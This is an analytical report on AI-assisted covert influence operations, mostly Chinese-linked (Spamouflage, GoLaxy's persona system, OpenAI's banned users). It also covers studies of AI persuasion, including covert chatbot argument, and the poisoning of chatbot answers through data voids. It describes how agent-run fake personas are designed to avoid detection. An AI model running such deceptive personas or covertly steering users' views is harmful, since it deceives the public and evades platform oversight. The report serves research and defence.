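In September 2023, Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities* described a new Chinese capability to generate AI images for posts that mimicked American voters. The images probably came from diffusion models, which gradually refine random noise into a picture that fits a written description. At this stage, a person still had to choose a divisive subject, such as race or the economy, then describe the picture and post it.

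Spamouflage was already using AI-made avatars to impersonate American voters during the 2022 midterms, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (Hanhijärvi, 2026), a study for a Helsinki research centre that serves the EU and NATO. That date may be a year too early, because Graphika, which examined the network's accounts individually, found such personas in 2023 and 2024.

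In April 2024, Microsoft's *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content* added that China was using fake accounts to poll Americans on what divided them most. Polling doesn't require AI, but operators can use the answers to decide which images to generate next. Microsoft thought the purpose was to sow division and possibly to influence the presidential election in China's favour. The first aim is better supported, since US intelligence analysts thought Beijing saw little advantage in either side winning.

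Taiwan had held its own presidential election that January. BTW Media's *China intends to use AI-generated misinformation to sabotage elections* summarises Microsoft's findings there. Spamouflage, which Microsoft calls Storm-1376, posted possibly AI-generated audio clips in which former candidates appeared to endorse their rivals. The group also spread AI-made memes accusing William Lai, the eventual winner, of corruption.

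Spamouflage used AI-generated newsreaders in the same election to promote "The Secret History of Tsai Ing-wen", an attack on the outgoing president. Such software turns a script into a video of a presenter reading it, so the operation needs no studio and no actor who speaks the language well. An analysis that Jao quotes found "practically no engagement from organic users". According to AI News (2024), Microsoft similarly wrote that the effect of Chinese AI content in general in swaying audiences "remains low".

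At least one network did much better. Hanhijärvi cites a group of more than 30 pro-Chinese YouTube accounts, exposed in December 2023, that had drawn over 120 million views. Pro-Chinese operators were increasingly using AI-generated voiceovers in such videos. The view count does not measure how many people believed the videos or how much the voiceovers helped them succeed.

### Posts, replies and performance reviews

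OpenAI began reporting publicly on the misuse of its models in February 2024. That May, it linked Spamouflage to a website that published personal information about Chinese dissidents. According to Hanhijärvi, Chinese-linked users in the early cases asked Western AI tools to translate articles, fix code and research political topics. By February 2025, OpenAI had found users who generated articles in Spanish attacking the United States and got them into mainstream Latin American media. Getting them published was a notable success, but it required editors or advertising departments to accept the articles, which a language model could not arrange.

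OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) covers ten operations, four of which probably came from China. Ben Nimmo told reporters that China was using "a growing range of tactics", according to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025).

In the operation that OpenAI named "Sneer Review", the operators used ChatGPT to write both comments and the replies to them. A main account, often created for a single post, published a comment, and other accounts replied. The operators also posted a TikTok video that falsely accused Mahrang Baloch, a Pakistani activist who had criticised Chinese investment, of appearing in a pornographic film. They generated 220 comments for it in English and Urdu. The video displayed 199 comments, most of which probably came from the operation.

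The same operators had ChatGPT write dozens of complaints about Reversed Front, a Taiwanese game about resisting the Chinese Communist Party. ChatGPT then wrote a long article claiming that the game had faced widespread backlash.

The accounts' names often did not match the languages they posted in. One account with a Korean name commented in Urdu, while others with Thai and Hebrew names commented in English. Apparently neither a person nor a model was matching the comments to the accounts.

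ChatGPT also wrote a performance review of the operation, covering timelines, platforms and account maintenance. The listed tasks began with logging in to each account and checking its activity, and the accounts' online activity closely matched these procedures. ChatGPT wrote the posts, the replies and the report to management, while staff apparently logged in to the accounts one by one. One user claimed to work for the Chinese propaganda department, but OpenAI could not verify this. Another document, an essay on how public security personnel should follow Xi Jinping's teachings, suggests a link to the police instead.

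Tweets by the main account typically got about 10,000 views, and two TikTok videos got 25,000 likes between them. The operation's two Facebook Pages had no followers. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three on the Breakout Scale if the X and TikTok figures were genuine, and lower if they were not. The operators had faked most of the comments on at least one video, so they may well have faked likes too.

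Operators in two smaller Chinese cases in the report used AI for planning and intelligence work. Those behind "Uncle Spam" generated posts for and against American tariffs, along with logos for invented groups of military veterans. They also asked ChatGPT when to post to get the most engagement. Meta had noticed in 2022 that the same group posted during Chinese working hours, when many Americans were asleep, so the operators may have been trying to correct that mistake. Most of the posts on X still got few or no likes.

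In the second, "VAGue Focus", the operators posed as journalists and consultants to seek information from people in the United States and Europe. They used ChatGPT to write biographies for these personas and translate their messages, including an offer of $2,000 an hour for an interview about American economic policy. In what looked like marketing material, the operators described using machine learning to identify influential people and run social media campaigns. OpenAI found only nine X accounts and one website.

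### Software that taps the screen

The June 2025 report also describes an important step towards agents, though it classes the case as hacking rather than an influence operation. OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to Keyhole Panda and Vixen Panda, two hacking groups that others had publicly attributed to China. One user was working on code to control a fleet of Android phones, simulating swipes and taps to post and like content on Twitter, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

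The Times named the same four platforms for the 2026 campaigns. They are obvious choices for anyone who wants a Western audience, so the match is not evidence of a connection.

Users in the same investigation asked for help installing language models such as DeepSeek on their own machines. A local model and a program that can operate a phone are the two main parts of an agent that runs fake accounts. OpenAI does not report that anyone combined the two. The requests may have come from different people, and the phone software might have been for spam or fraud.

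That October, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), an update with the same title, drew on more than 40 networks the company had disrupted since early 2024. It found that operators had repeatedly added AI to their existing ways of working instead of designing new ones around it. An office that already assigns comments to its staff can have a chatbot write them without changing anything else, but it would have to reorganise to hand the accounts to agents.

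OpenAI also increasingly found operators using several AI models. One group of Chinese-speaking hackers used ChatGPT to write fraudulent emails and to research what more they could automate with DeepSeek. OpenAI could not tell whether they went on to automate more of their work.

### What the GoLaxy documents describe

In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, an adviser at Vanderbilt University, a link to 399 pages of Chinese documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that he first took them for spam, then noticed photographs of prominent Americans. The Times reported on the documents in August 2025, and the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) released them that September. Goldstein and Benson, in *The GoLaxy Documents*, made the archive public so others could examine the evidence directly, which nobody can yet do for the 2026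 campaign.

The documents describe a product called the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Benson and Goldstein write in *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) that the company collects social media posts, uses them to profile particular users, and then engages those users through AI personas that adapt to them.

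This differs from the usual approach of addressing a group. Carol Denby, the invented school secretary, had to appeal to a whole harbour town. A system like GoLaxy's could use a shopkeeper's posts to identify his worry about parking, then introduce him to a friendly stranger who shares it. Goldstein told The Record that in his work a decade earlier, he sorted people into clusters using 10 or 20 variables, and that this was considered good enough.

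GoLaxy also kept files on 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress, and on thousands of right-wing influencers. The files show that the company was interested in these Americans, but not that it tried to influence them. It could have compiled the files for intelligence officers, for a future campaign or to impress a customer.

### Did GoLaxy use its system?

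The AI Incident Database (2025), which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists three alleged uses of AI by Chinese operators. All three reportedly involved simpler work than a personal conversation with an AI persona.

| Period | What GoLaxy allegedly did | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Followed 180,000 Hong Kong accounts on Twitter as part of an effort against critics of the National Security Law | Monitoring |
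| 2022–2023 | Used fake Facebook accounts to amplify praise for China's Zero Covid policy | Amplification |
| December 2023 to January 2024 | Recommended messages to weaken Taiwan's Democratic Progressive Party before the election | Advice |

All three also came before DeepSeek released R1, its best-known model, in 2025. So they are not evidence that the company had deployed personas based on R1, even if GoLaxy's later plans relied on it.

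Accounts of GoLaxy's progress differ. The Record describes its persona system as "already operational" in Hong Kong, Taiwan and possibly the United States. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese industry for the German Marshall Fund, reports that researchers found the fake accounts in GoLaxy's files to be at an early stage and apparently not yet part of sophisticated campaigns. The company was experimenting with systems that produce and distribute comments, shares and likes autonomously, and such systems seemed to be mostly in testing across the industry.

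Ohlberg's reading is more convincing because companies have a reason to exaggerate in documents that customers or officials may see, as the operators of "VAGue Focus" probably did. The same GoLaxy files also record a shortage of funding and trouble creating Facebook personas. These admissions are more credible than the company's boasts, since a company gains little by inventing such problems.

The design of the personas also limits how quickly GoLaxy could add more. To look human, each persona posts from one device with a stable internet address and keeps to one time zone. A model can write biographies quickly, but each new persona also needs its own device or a convincing imitation of one.

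### GoLaxy's reply

GoLaxy denied the allegations when the Times asked for comment, and it says it is not affiliated with any government agency, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025). Around the same time, Goldstein saw pages disappear from the company's website, including an entire section on its government relationships. The company could have removed them to hide something or just on a lawyer's advice, but the removal made its denial harder to check.

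GoLaxy's denial is difficult to accept as it stands. The company grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences, and its chairman, Cheng Xueqi, is also the institute's deputy director. Ohlberg adds that the company had publicly listed security and military bodies among its clients. GoLaxy may mean only that no agency owns or commands it, which could be true even if it serves the state. Defense One (2025) notes that there is no public confirmation of direct government control.

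### The market for online commenters

GoLaxy belongs to a large industry whose main customers are inside China. In 2016 the central government required government bodies at every level to respond promptly to public anger online. Police departments, hospitals, universities and tax offices began to buy software that warns them of criticism. Many suppliers also sell tools for answering it.

Ohlberg describes a system called "Army Dog", which lets an administrator assign tasks to human commenters, give them talking points, time their comments and track what they post. A rival product mainly monitors staff, simplifies their tasks and evaluates their performance. Such systems mainly manage people, though companies call them "smart". The performance review in "Sneer Review" is consistent with this kind of staff management.

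Chinese operators have a stronger reason to automate foreign influence campaigns than domestic ones. At home they can recruit from millions of native Chinese speakers, including a volunteer network of 20 million organised through the Communist Youth League. Staff who can argue convincingly in English or Japanese are much scarcer, and language models help make up for the shortage.

A lack of computing power may have slowed this work. Benson and Goldstein analysed another leak, from the Chinese surveillance company Geedge Networks, whose researchers wanted to use language models to sift huge amounts of intercepted data. In 2024 the researchers complained of "GPU limitations", a shortage of the chips that run AI models, and turned to simpler methods. But monitoring a population takes far more computing than running a few hundred fake accounts, so the shortage would have hindered a mass campaign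 more than an experiment.

### A prompt left in an article

In February 2026, a research team led by Austin Wang, a political scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, and the research organisation RAND, found an AI prompt in an article on a Chinese content farm. Content farms publish large numbers of cheap articles, often to earn advertising money. Jao reports that the prompt was a request for a version aimed at Taiwanese readers, in traditional Chinese characters, historically accurate and no longer than 500 words. The prompt was deleted within two minutes but remained in the post's editing history.

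The prompt named Taiwanese readers, which is good evidence that they were the intended audience. Traditional characters alone would have been weaker evidence, since people in Hong Kong use them too. A model clearly rewrote an existing text. Most likely, an employee copied too much from a chatbot window, noticed the mistake and corrected it, which would mean that a person posted what the AI wrote. But a program could have made the same error if it published the text automatically and another program checked it afterwards.

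The prompt does not show who ordered the article. A content farm could want Taiwanese readers for political reasons or just for advertising revenue, and the prompt's request for historical accuracy fits either motive.

### The campaign against Takaichi

The same month, OpenAI published its report on the user linked to Chinese law enforcement, who called the covert work "cyber special operations". In mid-October 2025 this user had asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia and soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused the request, which included sending Japanese politicians complaints from invented foreign residents and using fake accounts to stir up anger over the cost of living.

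About two weeks later, the user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report. The campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT, and OpenAI found matching posts online. The posts used a hashtag calling Takaichi a "right-wing symbiont", which the operators apparently later replaced with more idiomatic Japanese. One account on Pixiv, a Japanese site for artists, posted five cartoons and labelled four of them AI-generated. The cartoons did not seem to come from OpenAI's models, so the operators had probably used another company's tool.

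Hardly anyone saw the content. The most popular YouTube video that OpenAI found had four views, the most viewed meme on Pixiv had 108, and the tweets typically had no engagement. According to the user, platforms removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days.

According to one of the user's reports, 300 operators in a single province were working on Chinese and foreign platforms. According to another, a unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of the posts (less than 0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments. Some of those shares may have come from the operation's own accounts.

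A monthly report claimed that teams in the province had experimented with the language models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The user's updates listed monitoring, profiling, translation, writing and internal documents as tasks AI helped with, but not running accounts.

Operators also allegedly disguised themselves as US immigration officials to warn a dissident, and put up hostile posters near the homes of a critic's relatives. According to the updates, some dissidents posted less or gave up entirely because of such harassment. If this is true, these were the operation's most serious effects, and they depended little on AI.

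### What Chinese military researchers wanted

According to Hanhijärvi, researchers in the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, had been writing about using AI to manipulate social media abroad since at least 2018, years before these cases. They wanted AI to produce fake content more efficiently, react to users' moods in real time and simulate grassroots support over long periods.

A newer concept, "algorithmic cognitive warfare", means influencing individual users through the algorithms that decide what they see. Chinese scholars expect AI to matter most for collecting and analysing detailed data on those users. According to Hanhijärvi, Chinese operators have shifted in recent years from flooding platforms with material towards this kind of targeting. GoLaxy's profiles fit that description, but the campaign against Takaichi, with its shared hashtag and repeated memes, looks more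 like the older method.

The researchers also worried that Western AI tools would carry Western "biases". This concern gives Chinese state bodies a political reason to prefer Chinese models, besides the practical reason that OpenAI can read their requests and ban them.

Articles by military researchers are limited evidence of what operators do, because armed forces study many methods they never adopt. Investigators have also linked China's best documented operations to the police, not the army. Hanhijärvi, whose data collection ended in September 2025, concludes that AI had not yet fully transformed Chinese operators' tactics and most of their AI-assisted operations had very limited impact.

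### Still using ChatGPT in 2026

Some Chinese operators were still using a Western chatbot not long before the Times report. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), published in June, describes two groups. The first produced the comments and cartoons about data centres. It also had ChatGPT write messages in which invented Chinese immigrants urged a YouTuber to get a former Chinese police officer to talk about America's "dark side". The group was trying to reach a real person's audience, a tactic OpenAI considered new.

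The second group called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion. It requested bulk comments in a colloquial tone with strict length limits, and cartoons about tariffs that showed Donald Trump but never Xi Jinping. OpenAI gave it the lowest rating on the Breakout Scale. Accounts that probably belonged to the same network also falsely claimed that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data. OpenAI's models did not write those posts.

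OpenAI found it ironic that both groups used American AI to attack American technology policy, and could not explain the choice. The groups may have found ChatGPT's English better, or lacked the skill or equipment to run a model themselves. Chinese operators automated their work at different rates. One provincial police team was reportedly testing local models while another office was pasting requests into a chatbot.

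### How the 2026 campaign compares

The table sets the campaign in the Times report beside the earlier ones. The OpenAI column combines several separate operations from 2025 and 2026.

| | Spamouflage | OpenAI's Chinese cases | GoLaxy | 2026 campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms | More than 50, including Facebook, X and YouTube | Mainly X and TikTok, with smaller efforts elsewhere | Twitter and Facebook, according to reports on the leak | Unknown |
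| Audience | Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese speakers abroad, Americans | Americans, Taiwanese, Japanese, Pakistanis, dissidents | Hong Kong and Taiwan; profiles of Americans | Unknown |
| Message | Praise for Beijing, attacks on critics, divisive US issues | Tariffs, data centres, Taiwan, attacks on critics | Support for Beijing's policies, criticism of Taiwan's ruling party | Unknown |
| Model used | None for most of its early history; later image, voice and video generators | ChatGPT; also DeepSeek and Qwen, by one user's account | DeepSeek, according to reports on the leak | Chinese open-weight model, name unknown |
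| Human role | Staff chose, copied and posted material | People wrote prompts and apparently ran the accounts | Mostly unknown; autonomous posting in testing | Unknown; "limited" for all the campaigns together |
| Scale | 7,704 Facebook accounts removed in 2023 | From nine X accounts to a claimed network of thousands | Number of fake accounts unknown | Unknown |
| Reach | Very low, with a few exceptions | Usually little or none; higher figures in one case may be fake | Unknown | Unknown |

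The 2026 campaign appears to have differed from earlier operations in its choice of model. Most of OpenAI's cases relied at least partly on ChatGPT, whereas officials told the Times that the 2026 campaign used open models. Using open models was not entirely new, given the provincial team's reported experiments and GoLaxy's plans.

The reduced human role would be a much bigger change, and it is plausible. By mid-2025, Chinese users were working on software to operate phones and installing models locally, and GoLaxy was testing autonomous posting. But the only evidence that a Chinese group combined these tools and ran accounts with them is the officials' statements. The officials' word, "experimented", would also describe GoLaxy's work a year earlier. GoLaxy is therefore an obvious candidate for the unnamed operator, but so are its many competitors, and no published evidence connects any of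 these companies to the campaign.

The public record provides no basis for comparing the 2026 campaign with Spamouflage on platforms, audience, message, scale or reach. Claims that the 2026 campaign was larger, better targeted or more persuasive are therefore unsupported. The agent-run network could have had fewer accounts than the police office in Beijing and reached fewer people than Harlan's video about Biden.

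## Do such campaigns reach people and change their minds?

Most influence operations that investigators have measured reached few real people, and there is even less evidence that they changed anyone's mind. The summaries of the New York Times report contain no figures for the Chinese campaign's reach or effect. Experiments show that AI can change people's opinions in a long conversation, but fake accounts seldom have the chance to hold such conversations.

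### Output, reach, engagement and opinion

Reports on influence operations often conflate four measures. Output is how much an operation publishes, and reach is how many real people see it. Engagement is how those people respond, such as by liking, sharing or replying. Changed opinion is the difference between what people think afterwards and what they would have thought without the operation.

An influence operation can post a lot and change almost no one's opinion. For example, the forty fake accounts in the harbour town could each post ten comments a day against the pier for 30 days, 12,000 comments in all, and still persuade almost none of the residents.

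| Measure | Invented result after 30 days |
|---|---|
| Output | 12,000 comments |
| Reach | 400 real residents saw at least one comment |
| Engagement | 50 likes and replies from real residents, many of them hostile |
| Changed opinion | One resident who supported the pier now opposes it |

The marketing firm could truthfully report 12,000 comments, but only the last row matters to its client. Measuring it would require surveying the residents and comparing them with similar people who had not seen the comments. Engagement is a poor substitute because a resident may like a comment because she already agreed with it, while another may change his mind without clicking on anything.

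DiResta says that "evidence of effort is not evidence of impact." Her example is the six networks that Twitter disclosed before the 2022 midterms. Most of their tweets got no likes, though one got 31,303 engagements. Real Americans still dominated the conversations that the networks were trying to enter.

DiResta's October 2026 analysis, *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, begins with how propagandists use AI in their work. Iranian state propagandists had Claude draft the doctrine for their campaigns and plan the Supreme Leader's funeral, and a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, used it to produce large numbers of articles. These cases are good evidence that AI helps propagandists work, but not that it helps them change public opinion, which DiResta treats as a separate question.

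### Persuasion in a long conversation

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that AI can persuade. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, run between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human without being told which, and then rated it again. A typical conversation had six exchanges and lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the changes in ratings with those in a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

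The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | Additional points for AI |
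|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI therefore moved opinion by about 13 points. The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the gap to 4.1 points.

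The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who had talked to AI gave 21.3 pence more.

The AI's advantage apparently came from how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

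Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Readers may therefore not penalise a covert account for inventing facts.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, most of the effect had faded. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The survey also found no detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

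### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

The participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a political issue. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it covertly argues with them. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group got a chatbot that argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second got an unmodified chatbot, and the third got the unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

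Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's views differ. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, more than ten times as much. On a question with two answers, these shifts equal 1 and 21 percentage points.

The covert chatbot may have failed because disguised arguments are weak, or because people rarely brought up the policy and so gave it few chances to argue. Either way, the practical result for an operator is much the same. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot make its users have an openly persuasive conversation.

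### Why a comment from a fake account is different

Neither result necessarily applies to fake accounts on social media. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Most experiments test only acceptance, because participants have to read the message. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) likewise notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on "enforced exposure".

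A campaign's effect can depend heavily on how many people respond. In the 2026 midterms, some American campaigns used AI chatbots to text with voters. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), one campaign reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. Even if everyone who replied moved by 13 points, as in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the average shift across all targeted voters would be about 0.2 points. If that shift faded at the same rate as in the experiments, about 0.03 points would remain some months later.

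That campaign is an imperfect test, because CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that used such texts mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them. Voters also had to reply before a conversation could begin, while a fake account can reach people who only read its comments.

However, a comment has room for only a claim or two, and its author usually gets no chance to answer objections. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), an earlier study with the same lead author as the debating experiments, compared conversations with single messages written by AI. Conversations were 41% more persuasive with one model and 52% more with another. These figures imply that the single messages still moved opinion by about seven points, so a written message can persuade people who read it. But the participants had been recruited to pay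 attention, and someone scrolling through Facebook can ignore a stranger's comment.

The experiments could also underestimate the influence of fake accounts, because they mostly tested one persuader at a time. A network can show a reader comments from dozens of apparent neighbours who all agree. If people are swayed by what others seem to think, those comments could influence the reader in a way that a long conversation with a single persuader cannot.

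### From changed beliefs to shared posts

A social media campaign also depends on people passing on its message. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with an AI model that argued either for or against it. The model could raise belief in the theory as well as lower it, though later corrections reversed the increase. When participants wrote mock social media posts, the conversations promoting the theory had little effect on what they wrote, while those debunking it had a large effect. If the same is true outside the laboratory, a covert operator could convince some readers without getting many of them to spread the message.

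*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that AI can also move people to act politically, for instance by signing petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues, citing that paper, caution that an AI's effect on attitudes can be unrelated to its effect on behaviour. An operator who wants to discourage people from voting therefore can't assume that the arguments that change their opinions most will also stop them from voting.

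Researchers also simulate whole campaigns. *IO Factory*, a system described by Schroeder (2026), has run simulations with up to 100,000 agents and records which agents saw each message and how their "beliefs" changed. It can help investigators trace how a message spreads, but the beliefs are variables the researchers configured, not real people's views.

### A measurement from a real platform

Researchers at Clemson University came closer to measuring the effect of a real covert campaign on a real platform. Darren Linvill, who also searched for the data centre posts, and Patrick Warren, co-director of the same research group, describe their method in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, a Tech Policy Press interview (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026). They followed 11 invented stories about luxuries that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, or his wife had supposedly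 bought, which the Russian campaign Storm-1516 spread between 2023 and 2025.

Each story contained a word that hardly anyone had used in connection with Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier" in a story that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of the brand's jewellery. The researchers could therefore track each story by counting posts on X that mentioned both "Zelenskyy" and its unusual word, before and after it appeared. Posts about a story rose from practically zero to an average of 8% of all posts on X about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

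That is a large effect on conversation for a covert campaign, but a keyword count doesn't measure belief, since it can include people who mocked or denied the story. The Russians also distributed their stories very differently from a network of new accounts. They planted each story online and then spread it through influencers whose audiences were already inclined to believe it. Ordinary users picked it up from the influencers, often without knowing where it came from. Hundreds of AI agents could write more stories than Storm-1516, but they would still need someone with an audience to share them.

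### The argument over scale

Kyle Crichton, the Georgetown researcher who told the Times that agents can blend in, also expects agent-led campaigns to become more common as the technology spreads, according to The Jerusalem Post. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Bloomberg that AI tools could help foreign operators identify audiences and make their interference more effective. He called this "a significant evolution in the threat" (Drozdiak, 2026, in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*). These predictions don't establish that any agent-run campaign has changed opinions.

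One reason to worry about scale is that an operator can make up for comments that rarely persuade anyone by posting a great many. In the earlier example, agents posted 10,000 comments a day for about $500. Suppose one comment in 10,000 changes a vote. The operator would then change one vote a day and need almost 14 years to change 5,000. With 100 times as many accounts, changing 5,000 votes would take 50 days and cost $2.5 million, which a government could easily afford.

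But this calculation holds only if the millionth comment works as well as the first. People have limited time to read, so extra comments increasingly compete for the same readers. A hundredfold increase in accounts would also give a platform far more chances to notice the network. Scale therefore helps most if the accounts blend in well enough to avoid removal and reach new readers.

Tadepalli thinks persuasive AI has had so little visible effect because it is hard to get people's attention. He argues that people in experiments volunteer their time, and that their willingness to take part suggests they don't hold their views very strongly. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also accepts that AI is persuasive but thinks turning that ability into real influence may be harder.

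Tadepalli's evidence from the 2026 midterms is weaker than his argument about attention. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side. He reasons that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans would have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Polls can be wrong for many reasons, and Republicans might have done even worse without the advertisements. Advertisements also differ from agents that talk to people, so their failure would be little evidence that such agents don't work.

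He also points to the low ratings of covert operations on the Breakout Scale. In OpenAI's first report on such operations, none of the five rated higher than Category Two. These ratings and Spamouflage's years of low engagement support the view that reach is a serious limit. *America Resilient in the Face of Aggressive Foreign Malign Influence* (2024), a report by the American think tank FDD, similarly found that in the 2024 US elections AI had helped Russia, Iran and China produce more material, often of low quality, without making it more persuasive.

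However, FDD warns that researchers may have missed the more sophisticated operations. If agents do help accounts blend in, the most successful agent-run networks will be the least likely to appear in the statistics. But a network could also go undetected because nobody reads its posts.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that pieces of digital content differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. An operator may therefore gain more from doubling a post's audience than from improving its argument. This favours publishing at scale, but only if more posts bring more readers. But the researchers also expect platforms to make it harder for AI to reach people, by checking more strictly who is using an account.

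Present evidence suggests that blending in is more useful to an operator than having many accounts. The Iranian network that Meta removed had only 35 accounts but about 79,400 Instagram followers, while many networks with thousands of accounts had almost no audience. This suggests that a few accounts can attract attention if people choose to follow them, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's mind, and nobody has shown that agents built that following.

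The number of people an operation has reached when it is discovered can also understate what its operator has gained. One Russia-linked operation used ChatGPT to build a credible-looking research institute, with papers, an index and a list of real experts who had never agreed to be on it. The operation's posts reached few people, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, but the institute could have made later material more credible if nobody had exposed it.

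### Effects without persuasion

An operation can influence a decision without changing anyone's opinion on the issue. A councillor in the harbour town might read the forty accounts' complaints, conclude that most residents oppose the pier, and vote against it, even though the residents' views have not changed. Linvill argues, in discussing Storm-1516, that altering a conversation can mislead policymakers about what the public believes. Such an operation needs a few important readers, and having many accounts helps because it makes the false majority look bigger.

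Influence campaigns can also reach people indirectly, through search tools and chatbots. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared that falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated falsehoods from the video, which was linked to Russia and probably AI-generated, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A voter who would have ignored the video might believe the same claim from a familiar company's AI tool.

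The problem is worst on subjects that mainstream news outlets hardly cover. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on them. About 70% of each model's 128 answers repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned websites. GDI, which studies disinformation, chose subjects where it expected the models to be vulnerable, so the figure does not describe their answers in general. But the test shows that an article with almost no human readers can still reach people through a model. Comments on Facebook or TikTok may be less useful for this than websites, which search tools can retrieve more easily.

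Fact-checkers can spread a claim too. Operation Overload, a Russian operation, asked news organisations and fact-checkers to investigate its own false stories. Its posts got little genuine engagement, but FDD reports that it tricked fact-checking organisations into spreading its narratives more than 250 times.

Harassment requires even less reach, because the only reader who matters is the target. A hundred hostile replies can drive a journalist off a platform even if nobody else sees them. *Engineered Fear*, from the National Iranian American Council (NIAC), argues that Israeli AI disinformation operations aimed to exhaust and isolate Iranians and Iranian Americans who opposed war, rather than win a debate with them. NIAC campaigns for diplomacy with Iran and counts its own community among the targets, so it is not a neutral judge of the operators' aims. But the mechanism is plausible, and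 the Chinese user whom OpenAI banned reported that some dissidents had posted less or given up after harassment. Agents would make such abuse cheaper to run, and persuasion experiments would not detect the damage.

Covert campaigns may also reduce general trust. The Soufan Center's *War on Minds* (2026) describes a loss of trust that influence operations both cause and benefit from. Once people know that a fluent, friendly stranger may be a machine, they have reason to doubt real strangers too. Some operators exploit this distrust by exaggerating their own power. In 2024, an Iranian operation called Bushnell's Men claimed to have hacked over 1,000 American websites, but FDD could not confirm the claim.

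Public warnings can add to the distrust. DiResta worries that people will use the Chinese accounts on X as an excuse to dismiss Americans who really oppose data centres, much as some on the American left blamed "Russian bots" after 2016. Coverage of the unnamed Chinese accounts in the Times report carries the same risk. DiResta still thinks platforms should remove failed networks before they build credibility, but she wants platforms to disclose how small the audience was.

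## What can platforms, AI developers and governments do about agent-run campaigns?

Platforms have the best chance of stopping an agent-run campaign, because its fake accounts have to operate on a platform whichever model controls them. AI developers can cut off operators who use a model on the developer's servers, but can do almost nothing about downloaded copies. Governments can investigate a campaign's sponsors, though they can rarely arrest people who work for another state.

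| Defender | What it can see | What it can stop | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|---|
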